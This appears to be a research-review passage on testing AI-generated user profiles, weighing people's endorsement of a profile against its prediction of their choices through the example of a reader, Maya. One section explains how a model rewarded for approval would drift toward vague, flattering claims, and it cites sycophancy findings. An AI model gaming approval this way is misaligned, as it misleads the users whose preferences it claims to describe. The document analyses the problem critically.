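Studies have reached different conclusions about how accurately people can state their weights. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) gives the strongest evidence that they can do so accurately. Across its studies, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that best explained their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. People's reports were more accurate than informed observers' guesses, and much more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had expected. The researchers caution that they tested people in controlled settings.

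Parents choosing schools did less well. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports an average correlation of only 0.39 between the importance parents gave to each feature of a school and the weight it had in their choices. For the feature parents reported least accurately, the correlation was 0.11. But people can misjudge how much several features matter and still be right about most of the choices that follow. When the researchers replaced the weights inferred from parents' choices with the weights parents stated, the predicted choice changed in 464 of 2,828 cases, or about 16%.

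A low correlation can also result from the researchers' methods. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two imperfect reconstructions, one by a statistical model and one by the person. If they don't match, either could be wrong. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats high blood pressure and excess weight as interchangeable signs, because real patients tend to have both. If the researchers invent patients with only one of these signs, the doctor may use whichever is present. The model will then give each sign moderate weight, and the doctor's claim that both are very important may be more accurate.

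How researchers ask also matters. In many of the older studies, people rated the importance of each attribute once, after hundreds of judgments. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment in which people reported after every judgment what they were relying on, and those reports closely matched the statistical weights. In another study, researchers interviewed 19 flight instructors in detail about how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than the statistical weights did.

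Even so, when Reilly and Doherty predicted participants' new judgments, the estimated weights were more accurate than the stated ones in almost every case. People who could recognise their policy still could not state it precisely enough to predict their judgments as well as a model fitted to their behaviour.

### Which claims people judge well

Together, these studies suggest that Maya's agreement is better evidence for some claims than for others. The ranking below is an inference, because none of them had people judge all these kinds of claim in a single profile.

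| Kind of claim | Example | How far to trust Maya's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A recent event, with the record in view | She asked for the housing contracts in September. | A long way, because she can check it. |
| What she pays attention to | She looks for links to documents. | Fairly far, since the doctors' ratings followed what they looked at. |
| How much something affects her choices | Sources matter more to her than length. | With caution, because accuracy varied widely between studies. |
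| A lack of interest, inferred from silence | She doesn't care about health news. | Very little, especially after she reads a fluent explanation. |
| A broad trait | She is a thoughtful reader. | Very little, because most people would accept it. |

A person's agreement is most trustworthy for recent and specific claims, but Wu's experiment shows that even then it can be wrong. Participants had made their choices less than a second before the page misreported them. They had little reason to care about the replies, and they couldn't look back at their choices. Maya can judge a claim about September much better with the transcript in front of her than from memory.

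If people tend to agree too easily, her "no" is usually more informative than her "yes", because she had to overcome that tendency to give it. The exception is a claim that embarrasses her, which she might reject even if it is true. The national security participant suggested a reason for inaccurate questionnaire answers that applies here too: "you make yourself feel better".

### What happens if a system aims for approval

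If developers reward a model for writing profiles that people accept, they also reward it for leaving out anything people might reject. Suppose a claim about Maya contains three details, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, and she rejects the claim if any detail is wrong. She will accept it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the model drops two details, she will accept it 90% of the time. If it writes only that she "sometimes" enjoys long reports, she will have little reason to reject the claim.

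Adding a condition such as "on Sundays" makes a claim more useful, while adding "sometimes" only makes it less likely to be wrong. A score based on approval alone doesn't distinguish between these changes. The table uses invented rates to show how often Maya and other news readers accept two claims when they all see the same text about themselves.

| Claim | Maya accepts | Other readers accept |
|---|---|---|
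| "Prefers stories that link to contracts or other documents" | 80% | 30% |
| "Likes to understand what is really going on" | 95% | 93% |

A model that maximises Maya's approval would write the second claim, which is also the more flattering. But the gap between her acceptance rate and that of other readers favours the first claim, at 50 points compared with 2 for the second.

Flattery would work in much the same way. Maya would rather be someone who reads long investigations than someone who skims summaries on a train, and she accepts her profile's sentence about long reports even though her October choices are evidence against it. A model trained on approval would learn to write more sentences like it. Wu cites research showing that training on preferences from biased people can amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. That research is about models'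 replies, so extending it to profiles is an inference, but the incentive to flatter is the same.

Yun and colleagues found that answers based on people's chats, which were full of personal detail, scored far higher than generic ones. This suggests a limit to how much approval a model can win by being vague. A model that has detailed information about Maya can win her approval by being specific, so the incentive to be vague is strongest where it has the least information. The model could also learn to place an unsupported claim next to a true but trivial detail, such as her train to work, because accurate details make the whole text feel personal.

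Replacing Maya with a simulated reader would probably make the problem worse. Wu asked 13 language models to choose between two replies, then told them the other reply was much better and they should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. A model that changes its choice so easily under pressure would be a poor judge of a profile written to win its approval.

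## Studies that apply both tests to the same people

If people recognised themselves in exactly those profiles that predict their choices, a tester could run only the easier test. Checking whether they do means running both tests on the same people and comparing the results. Few researchers have done this, and most of them drew their profiles from listening records or ratings, not from conversation.

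### Music profiles at Deezer

The most direct comparison is the Deezer study by Sguerra and colleagues, in which 64 employees each rated 17 short profiles of someone's taste in music. Twelve described the employee. Three language models each wrote four of these, one each from the employee's last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days of listening. The other five described strangers, and all 17 appeared in random order. The researchers measured how far the rating of each of the employee's own profiles exceeded the employee's median rating of the strangers' profiles.

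Employees generally rated their own profiles above the strangers'. Ratings differed significantly by writing model (p = 0.006), with Llama 3.2 scoring highest, but not by length of listening period (p = 0.19). Both p-values are approximate because the test appears to have treated all 1,088 ratings as independent, although they came from only 64 people. Llama's profiles were also the longest, and they often named artists and songs even though the prompt called for more general descriptions. One participant said they preferred the profiles that named artists they listened to. Easily recognised details may explain part of Llama's lead.

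One employee's ratings show how much a profile's wording can matter. All three models received the same 15 tracks, mostly electronic and Latin music with a few recordings for sleep and relaxation. The employee gave 4 out of 7 both to DeepSeek's profile, which left out the sleep music, and to Llama's, which described some "calming and atmospheric soundscapes". The employee gave 7 to Gemini's profile, which suggested that the person used the sleep and relaxation recordings to relax or as background.

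The researchers then used the same profiles to recommend music. They trained a model to convert profiles and track descriptions into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match, and used it to rank tracks for each profile. Each employee's test set contained ten tracks they had played that year, none of them used in the profile, and 1,000 they hadn't played. One of the two scores was the share of the ten played tracks that ranked in the top ten.

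When Gemini or DeepSeek wrote the profiles, recommendations improved as the listening period grew longer, but ratings hardly changed. People who listened to popular tracks got better recommendations but didn't rate their profiles any higher. Overall, higher-rated profiles led to slightly better recommendations when Llama or Gemini wrote them, with no clear relationship for DeepSeek.

A weak relationship between two noisy measurements can conceal a stronger one. If a profile would put 30% of a person's tracks in the top ten in the long run, a test with ten tracks will typically miss that figure by about 14 points. The standard correction uses reliability, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences:

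> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of recommendation scores)

If the two tests had reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.25, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2. Nobody knows the real reliabilities in this study, so the weak result could mean that the tests measure different qualities, or that ten tracks are too few to measure them reliably.

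The test tracks also came from the same year as the profiles. A 365-day profile summarised that whole year, while a 30-day profile was also tested on the eleven months it did not cover, which favours the longer periods. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well profiles predict what people will play next. The recommender had also trained on these employees' profiles, and volunteers who work for a music service may be unusually good at recognising descriptions of taste.

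One participant's comments suggest a reason for real disagreement between the tests. The profiles sometimes highlighted genres the participant didn't care about, because the participant had streamed one track or artist a lot. They also missed Brazilian funk and Afrobeat, which the participant loved but rarely played because they didn't know how to find good tracks. If tested on past plays, a profile would score higher for making the first mistake and no higher for correcting the second.

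### Profiles that people correct as they choose

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran two larger experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. A language model listed reasons for picking each option in many pairs, then condensed those reasons into ten named dimensions for the dilemmas and ten for the films. One film dimension was emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* at one end and *The Color Purple* at the other.

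After each choice, participants saw what the system would infer from it, on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". Depending on the version, they could either keep or remove the inference, or move it to another point on the scale. The system then looked for weights that fitted the person's choices while staying close to the weights their corrections implied. The study used held-out choices to test whether the corrections improved prediction.

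The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than random ones in both experiments. Participants' corrections consistently increased endorsement and could also improve accuracy, though less reliably. The two tests therefore agreed better than they did at Deezer. People may like a profile more after editing it, even if their edits don't make it more accurate.

In this design, each statement in a profile corresponds to a weight in the statistical model that makes the predictions, which avoids the problem of having a language model interpret the text. However, a profile can only cover the ten dimensions, so it probably couldn't include Maya's wish to know who signed the housing contracts.

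### Two results from the same people, but no comparison

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to 47 podcast listeners. GPT-4.1 wrote a profile of each listener from 90 days of listening. Each listener rated the profile's accuracy and about six recommended episodes, and GPT-4.1 used the profile to judge whether each episode would suit them. Given one episode that a listener liked and one that they didn't, GPT-4.1's judgements would favour the liked episode about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the full listening history instead of the profile gave about the same result, 65%.

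Most participants called their profile a reasonable summary, but they were more divided about whether it captured their deeper interests. Some profiles left out participants' favourite hosts. Fabbri and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4.1 predicted ratings better for people who found their profiles accurate. With six episodes per person, individual accuracy scores would have been very rough anyway. Participants also received their profiles before the recommendations, so reading a profile may have influenced how they rated the episodes.

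The best prediction tests are often run without an endorsement test. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes profiles that Spotify has deployed to millions of users. For a sample of users, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the person had played in a later period. Each ranking scored 1 if that track came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the person's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's. Random ordering would give 0.457, so a stranger's profile removed nearly all of the model's ability to pick the right track. This is strong evidence that the profiles contain personal information, but the researchers didn't ask users whether they recognised themselves in them.

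In their experiments, adding "no electronic music" to a profile moved recommendations towards electronic music, because the system responded to the topic but not to the "no". A listener could therefore sincerely endorse a sentence that makes their recommendations worse.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, report that people surveyed on a video platform were satisfied with the accuracy of the written descriptions of their interests, and that viewers' satisfaction improved in live trials. But these are group averages from separate studies, so they can't show whether the viewers who found their descriptions accurate were the ones who got better recommendations.

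### Stated priorities and what people reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, had far more data but tested something slightly different. They used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. Before chatting, participants used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. They never saw a profile, so their stated priorities are only a stand-in for endorsing one.

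Many of these priorities would make poor profile claims, because almost everyone shares them. On average, people rated the importance of factual replies at 88.7 out of 100 and helpful ones at 89.6. The researchers therefore identified which of seven attributes each person ranked above the others and tested whether people gave higher ratings to replies that were strong on those attributes. The result depended on how the researchers measured an attribute.

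| Measure | How it works for "factual" | Match with stated priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Text count | Counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Combined text features | Weights twelve features by how well they predict which replies people find factual | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions | Uses other participants' views of how factual the model's replies are | 0.85 |

The last column shows how many more points, on a 100-point scale, an attribute earned for each standard deviation of stated priority.

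The text counts were often poor measures of what readers perceive. The density of numbers and names had almost no association with how factual people found a reply, but people found longer replies more factual. When the researchers used only other people's impressions, the match was 0.93. It fell to −0.06 when they paired each priority with impressions of the wrong attribute, which works much like the stranger's profile in a prediction test. People who said they cared about an attribute favored models with a reputation for it.

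Noise may also explain the results, because other people's impressions average many judgements and so contain less of it than a measurement of a single reply. The middle result also didn't differ significantly from either of the others after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the table suggests that the choice of measure could affect whether a profile passes. The claim that Maya trusts articles linked to documents might fail if her tester counted links, but pass if other readers judged how well documented each article seemed.

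Concrete requests were more informative about length. Participants wrote comments after each conversation, and simple text rules identified the comments that asked for shorter or longer replies. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and their relative priorities on the sliders added no detectable information about this. The rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader found, so the result covers mostly explicit requests.

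People who ask for brevity may still prefer the longer of two replies. On average, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rivals received 5.6 extra points. Someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to request short replies would still have given it about 4.8 extra points. Typical replies were only 57 words long, so these people may have wanted less padding but still preferred 80 words to 40.

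*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds to the evidence for recording concrete tastes. With judged accuracy held constant, users differed most over links, emoji and tables, followed by hedging, length and bold text. Of these users, 46% disliked emoji, but only 9% preferred shorter replies. "Dislikes emoji" would therefore distinguish users much better than "wants accurate answers", and the user could check it quickly.

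Personal information did little to improve predictions of individual choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings put 65.8% of held-out pairs of replies in the right order. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better general model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried four ways of using stated priorities, and none gave a detectable gain.

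Despite these small gains, the researchers found stable differences in how much people cared about length and several other features. But participants had a median of only six conversations, and estimates of a person's preferences from one half of their conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half (0.02 on average). Simulations showed that so little data would produce correlations about this low even if the differences were real. The researchers also didn't give a language model a written profile, so they can't rule out that a good profile would do better. Kirk and colleagues, though, found only marginal gains from individual data when they fine-tuned models for 530 of the same people.

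### Sixty readers and their choices

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) also compared what people say with what they choose. They surveyed 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value in writing, then asked each of them to pick one text from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. A language model wrote a profile of each reader from 90 of the choices, and another predicted the remaining ten.

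| What the predicting model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The reader's survey answers | 61.4% |
| A profile written from 90 choices | 61.4% |
| Both | 61.3% |

The survey answers predicted choices as well as the written profile did, and combining the two didn't improve the predictions. Some of the survey, such as the part about gripping plots, could hardly have helped because the texts were extracts of about 150 words. The readers never saw their profiles, so their survey answers again stand in for endorsement.

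Both scores may be close to what a model can achieve without information about the reader. Three readers judged each pair, and a model with no personal information matched the majority in about 67% of pairs. The readers' rate of agreement with each other implies that each sided with the majority in roughly 79% of pairs. The model would then match an individual reader about 60% of the time (0.67 × 0.79 + 0.33 × 0.21). By this rough estimate, the profile added very little to either score.

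Chung and colleagues report a much higher score, about 76%, for a separate model fine-tuned on each reader's choices. That figure is probably too high, because they tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best test result. If ten models guessed at random on ten pairs each, the best of them would average about 74%. The real inflation is smaller because successive rounds of one model resemble each other, but it is unclear how much of the lead over written profiles would remain without it. A simpler statistical model without this advantage scored about 62%.

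### Profiles drawn from conversation

The ASPECT study by Shang and colleagues comes closest to testing conversational profiles in both ways, because the same people reviewed their profiles and ranked replies written from them. On a five-point scale, the system rated people's preciseness 1.7 points higher than they did themselves, yet they still tended to prefer its replies. The rankings show which replies people like, but not whether the profile predicts choices they make without it. The replies were also written from the unreviewed profiles, so the rankings can't show whether people's corrections would have improved the replies.

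Yun and colleagues found that participants mostly preferred survey-based charts of their values to chat-based ones, but didn't test either kind of chart on held-out choices. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study in which a profile is written from a person's conversations, judged by that person and tested on their later choices.

| Study | People | Text | Endorsement measure | Prediction measure | Result |
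|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sguerra and colleagues | 64 Deezer staff | Profiles from listening records | Rating out of 7, compared with strangers' profiles | Ten played tracks ranked among 1,000 others | Weak positive link for two of three writing models |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 450 and 449 | Statements inferred from choices | Corrections and comparisons of profiles | Held-out choices | Corrections raised endorsement more consistently than accuracy |
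| Fabbri and colleagues | 47 podcast listeners | Profiles from listening records | Rating of the profile's accuracy | Ratings of recommended episodes | Profiles did moderately well on both, with no link reported |
| Chen, Zheng and Zhu | 1,396 PRISM participants | No profile | Stated priorities, as a stand-in | Order of replies in held-out conversations | Priorities matched reputations but didn't improve prediction |
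| Chung and colleagues | 60 readers | Profiles from choices, not shown to readers | Survey answers, as a stand-in | Held-out choices between texts | Survey and profile predicted equally well |
| Shang and colleagues | 20 employees | Profiles from work conversations | Review of the inferred scores | None, but people ranked replies | Replies from inferred profiles came first most often |

Only the Deezer study and the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people written claims about themselves and also reported how endorsement related to prediction. Both found some agreement, so Maya's approval is probably weak evidence that her profile predicts her choices, but neither result is strong enough for a tester to skip either test. At Deezer, the length of the listening period and a taste for popular music affected recommendations but not ratings, so a developer who looked only at ratings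 would have missed both effects.

The PRISM results also suggest that a profile should record people's requests in concrete terms. Maya complained in September that a summary left out who had signed the housing contracts, and the model turned this into a general preference for long investigative reports. "Wants to know who signed the contracts" is closer to what she said, and a short summary could satisfy it. The evidence for concrete wording comes only from requests about length, so her tester should still check whether the narrower claim predicts better.

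The missing study would work best if it tested each claim separately. For each claim, researchers would record whether the person accepts it and how much worse the reader model's predictions are without it. They could then compare each person's accepted and rejected claims, so it wouldn't matter if some people are easier to describe than others. Comparing whole profiles between people would take a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between endorsement and predictive gain, researchers would need about 194 people. With 64 people, they would have that chance only for correlations of about 0.34 or more.

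## What to do when the two tests disagree

Maya's tester can't wait for such a study, because Maya has already accepted a sentence saying she prefers long investigative reports to summaries, and her choices seem to contradict it. The tester collects a separate set of 30 choices, each between a long report and a summary of it. Maya picks the summary 21 times.

The sentence may be a guess by the model that wrote the profile, the reader model may have misapplied it, or it may be true only on some days. The disagreement alone therefore doesn't establish that she doesn't know herself or that she lacks the willpower to read what she likes. A score for the whole profile can't separate these possibilities, so the tester takes one disputed claim at a time and asks six questions in order.

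| Question | What the tester does | What a problem here would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the transcript support the claim? | Finds the messages behind it | The profile writer guessed or misread |
| 2. Did the reader model apply it as written? | Tests the claim on its own | The score reflects the reader |
| 3. Are there enough choices? | Counts the choices the claim covers | There may be no disagreement to explain |
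| 4. Does it hold only in some contexts? | Compares days, places and subjects | The claim needs a condition |
| 5. Has the person changed? | Compares early and late choices | The claim is out of date |
| 6. Does the person act against what they want? | Asks the person | The conflict is real |

The order matters because the early checks take little effort and can resolve the disagreement. Asking Maya about willpower first is risky because she might sincerely explain a conflict that was caused by a faulty reader model, just as some people in Wu's experiment justified choices they had never made.

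### Does the transcript support the claim?

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models' claims about a user go beyond the evidence. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job, a climbing trip and a cat that had knocked over the coffee. Each model did six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's home. A separate judge model split the responses into individual claims and gave each one of four labels.

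| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the person said | Someone who called a climbing trip "amazing" enjoys climbing. |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | Someone still watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl. |
| Stereotype | Relies on an assumption about a group | A software engineer has a modern, functional home. |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure. |

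Depending on the model, only 24% to 31% of claims were grounded, and 35% to 49% were stereotypes or fabrications (together called "over-inference"). A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

The rates would probably be lower for a profile like Maya's. Three facts are very little information, and a model can hardly describe a home that nobody has mentioned without inventing something. Over-inference reached 58% when models described a home, compared with 27% for gifts. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. So it makes sense to require a model to give evidence for every claim in a profile, and to have someone else check the profile. Models' own audits were a poor guide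 to which model to trust. The model that flagged the fewest of its own claims as over-inferences (13%) had the highest rate according to the judge (49%).

These labels describe how well the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The judge counted an unsupported claim as over-inference even if it matched the invented person's full description. The sentence about long reports in Maya's profile goes at least one step beyond her September complaint about a single summary, so its label can be "reasonable" at best. But she has since accepted the sentence, so the tester should record her acceptance as its source.

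The football sentence does worse, because the transcript contradicts it. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues made the same complaint when the system treated a single request as a habit: "I only asked you one time." Sun and colleagues' labels don't cover contradicted claims or claims too vague to check. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a label for each when it compares a rewritten profile with the original. Maya's tester can add both labels.

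If a claim fails this check, anything inferred from it must also be removed. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from ten people's real conversations, makes this a condition of valid annotation and reports that its own first attempt broke the rule. If the assistant had also concluded from the football sentence that Maya is busy on Saturday afternoons, deleting only the football sentence would leave that second mistake in place.

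### Did the reader apply the claim, and are there enough choices?

A score depends on the reader model as well as the profile, so the tester gives the reader only the disputed sentence and asks which option that sentence favours in each pair. It favours the long report every time, which matches her choice in 9 of the 30 pairs. With the full profile, the reader might score much better by using the sentence about her weekday mornings, and that would hide the disputed sentence's failure.

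If Maya had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% interval for the share of long reports she picks is 15% to 49%. Thirty choices are therefore just enough to suggest that she doesn't usually pick the long report.

These results would be much weaker evidence if the tester had checked all twelve claims in her profile and picked the one with the worst score. With twelve independent claims and no real preferences, at least one result this extreme would occur about 41% of the time. This is why the tester collected new pairs for a sentence already under suspicion instead of searching the October choices for a failure.

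### Does the claim hold only in some contexts?

Maya's total of 21 summaries hides a pattern.

| | Picked the summary | Picked the long report |
|---|---|---|
| **20 weekday pairs** | 18 | 2 |
| **10 weekend pairs** | 3 | 7 |

A new rule, "Maya prefers summaries on weekdays and long reports at weekends", predicts 25 of the 30 choices (18 on weekdays and 7 at weekends), compared with 9 for the original claim. If the day made no difference, a gap this large between weekdays and weekends would occur about 2 times in 1,000.

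Preferences often depend on context in this way. In their PRISM study of stated priorities, Chen and colleagues found that people gave longer replies about 5.6 extra points on average, and another 1.7 in conversations about controversial topics. For most features they measured, the weight people gave the feature varied at least as much between conversations as between people.

The weekday rule still needs to be tested on fresh choices, because the tester found it by looking at the same 30 choices it now predicts. The tester could equally have compared mornings with evenings, or phone with laptop, until something fitted. Splitting the choices into two groups and predicting the more common option in each never scores worse on those same choices than predicting the more common option overall, even if the split is meaningless.

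The weekday rule's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because always predicting the summary would get 21 of the 30 pairs right, only four fewer than the weekday rule. The two rules differ only at weekends, when Maya picked the long report seven times and the summary three times. If she had no weekend preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. The 30 choices are therefore good evidence that she picks summaries on weekdays and that weekends are different, but weak evidence that she prefers long reports at weekends. If she picks long reports 70% of the time at weekends, the tester needs nearly 50 new weekend pairs for an 80% chance of showing that she prefers them.

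Fresh choices can also show why weekdays matter. Maya may pick summaries because she is on a train, is reading on a phone or has only ten minutes. Her choices on a weekday off at home and on a long Saturday train journey would help separate these explanations. The tester should write down the rule before collecting the new choices and tell Maya about it only afterwards, since hearing it could change what she picks.

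Even if the rule predicted every new choice Maya made, it would only describe what she does. She must still say whether she wants the assistant to serve her habit of picking summaries on weekdays. She might say that summaries suit her commute, or that she is annoyed with herself for never finishing anything longer and wants the assistant to stop making longer pieces so easy to avoid.

### Has the person changed?

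The sentence may have been accurate in September but wrong by the time of the test. To check, the tester puts the 30 choices in date order. If Maya picked long reports for the first two weeks and summaries after that, a change of taste would explain the result better than the day of the week. If her nine long reports are instead spread across the whole period, a recent change is unlikely.

People's general statements about what they want seem to stay accurate over time. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 people their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. But people may readily agree with their own words, and a broad statement can stay true while narrower tastes change.

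Changes that follow an event in someone's life are easier to recognise. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a study in which 160 people rated the same 52 items in seven surveys and also rated preferences connected with events they were expecting. If a rating differed from their earlier forecast by at least two points, they could explain why. Maya's tester can similarly ask whether anything has changed since September, such as her job or her commute.

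Some people's preferences go back and forth. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contradictory memories about invented users, including people who repeatedly adopt a routine, abandon it and try again. The models recounted these histories accurately, but scored only 0.65 to 1.03 out of 4 for matching their confidence to the evidence. They tended to recommend fixed plans to users whose records showed that such plans didn't last. A profile can be wrong in the same way if it records the latest phase as a settled preference.

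### How people can act against what they want

If a disagreement survives the first five checks, the person may be choosing things they would rather not choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who only watches the guest eat can't tell whether the guest loves the chips and wants more or is hoping the host will take the bowl away.

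Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. If Maya were scrolling through a news feed, the model would work like this:

1. System 2 opens the feed only if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile.
2. After each story, there is a probability *p* that system 1 wants another. If it does, Maya reads on, whatever system 2 would prefer. The researchers call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.
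3. If system 1 doesn't want another story, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each story it remains interested with probability *q*, and once it loses interest, further stories are worth nothing to it.

Let *v* be the average value of a story while system 2 is interested, and *W* the value of whatever else Maya could do in the time one story takes. If she opens the feed, the averages for a visit are:

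> stories read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
>
> net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part containing *q* covers the stories she wants to read, and the part containing *p* covers those she reads after she would rather have stopped. The table compares two invented feeds, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| | q | p | Wanted stories | Unwanted stories | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
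| **Housing news** | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| **Political scandals** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Maya reads an average of five stories per visit from either feed, so an assistant that only counted stories would rate the feeds equally, even though the housing feed is worth ten times as much to her. If the scandal feed became more moreish, she would read more per visit, up to an average of six stories when *p* reached 0.8. Beyond that point, a visit would leave her worse off than not visiting, and she would stop opening the feed.

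Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to tell the two cases apart. A platform can ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with the time they do spend. It can also insert a break, since people who were only hooked are more likely to leave than people who are still interested. Maya's tester could pause the feed after a few scandal stories and see whether she comes back.

The researchers also consider users who choose from a menu, which is closer to Maya's situation. The user scans the options in random order and takes the first one that appeals to system 1. System 2 chooses only if none does. If each headline has a 30% chance of appealing to system 1, then system 1 makes 51% of the choices between two headlines and 83% of the choices among five. On this account, Maya's taps in a long list are weaker evidence of what she wants than her choices between two headlines.

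Some models of this kind treat a click as impulsive, but in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the deliberate system decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive system decides for how long. Under that model, Maya's decision to open a scandal story would reflect what she wants, though the twenty minutes she spent on it might not.

Kleinberg and colleagues show how people's choices can differ from their wishes, but they assume that the reflective preferences are the real ones, which won't always be right. Maya might like to think of herself as someone who reads long investigations, even though summaries serve her well. A gap between what she says and what she picks is therefore not enough to show that she acts against her own wishes. The tester needs further evidence, such as regret after reading or a willingness to have the assistant limit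 what it offers.

### Claims she accepts that do not predict her choices

One explanation is that the claim is an aspiration. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values: enrichment, the lasting benefit to the person, and temptation, its immediate appeal. A person picks the item with the highest score:

> score = w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

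The researchers assume that *w*, the weight on enrichment, is higher when people rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. The remaining weight goes to temptation. Suppose a long report has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while its summary has 5 and 6. When Maya chooses between them on the train, *w* is 0.4, so the report scores 4.4, the summary scores 5.6, and she picks the summary. When she reviews her profile, *w* is 0.8, so the report scores 6.8 and the summary 5.2, and she can honestly endorse long reports even though she still chooses summaries.

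One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. A test based on evenings at home would not have detected that preference. The tester can check for a similar pattern in Maya by asking her on Sunday to choose her reading for Monday. If she picks long reports on Sunday but summaries on Monday, the long reports are probably an aspiration that loses out to something more tempting.

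A claim can also be important to someone but rarely apply. Suppose Maya wants to hear at once about any safety problem in her block of flats, and this preference affects 2 of 200 test choices. Including it in her profile could raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if it matters more to her than everything else in the profile. Accuracy counts every choice equally, so the tester has to write extra pairs in which the claim applies, or ask Maya what she would give up for it.

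In other cases the test did not cover the claim. Each of the 30 pairs consisted of a report and its summary, so Maya's choices provide very little evidence about whether she trusts articles that link to documents. The tester should mark that claim "untested" rather than "failed", because it may be true.

### Claims that predict her choices but that she rejects

Maya opens stories about political scandals but doesn't want the assistant to choose them for her. If she agrees that her profile describes this habit correctly and says she regrets it, her case fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. Her clicks and her answer are both accurate, but they are evidence about different things.

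She might instead say that the sentence isn't true, and she could be right even though it predicts her choices. Most of the autumn's scandals may have involved the housing contracts, and she may have read about them because she follows housing policy. The tester can offer her a housing story with no scandal alongside a story about a minister's affair. If she keeps choosing the housing story, scandal was only correlated with what interested her, and the tester should remove the sentence.

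Maya might also reject a true claim because it embarrasses her. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants rated 15 of 215 inferences (7%) as accurate but uncomfortable. These tended to be about emotional matters, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, and confidential work such as unpublished research. Participants could hide any inference from the researchers, which probably made it easier to admit that one was accurate. Maya's tester can likewise let her answer in private and include the option "true, but I don't want it kept".

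The tester shouldn't treat a denial as proof of embarrassment, because then no answer Maya gave could count against the claim. If the claim still predicts her choices after the tester has tried the likely alternatives, and she still says it is false, the profile should record both facts.

### Record the conflict instead of averaging it

Maya picked the long report in 30% of the pairs. A profile that turned this into "slightly prefers summaries" or "likes articles of medium length" would suit neither her weekdays nor her weekends. A majority vote among past choices has the same problem. When Yang and colleagues took such votes among memories of context-dependent preferences, 28% of the votes were ties and about 72% had a margin of one memory or less.

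Some systems remove contradictions on purpose. The pipeline in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) filters out contradictory descriptions before it writes profiles from social media posts. That makes sense when two posts put someone's current home in different cities, but in Maya's case it could delete either her stated preference or the record of her weekday choices. Other systems lose conflicts by accident. When Yang and colleagues ran four memory systems on conversations containing conflicts, the best system kept 92% of the conflicts intact and the worst kept 46%.

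To keep the conflict visible, the tester gives the disputed claim an entry of its own.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Prefers long investigative reports to summaries |
| Source | Inferred from one complaint in September; Maya later accepted it |
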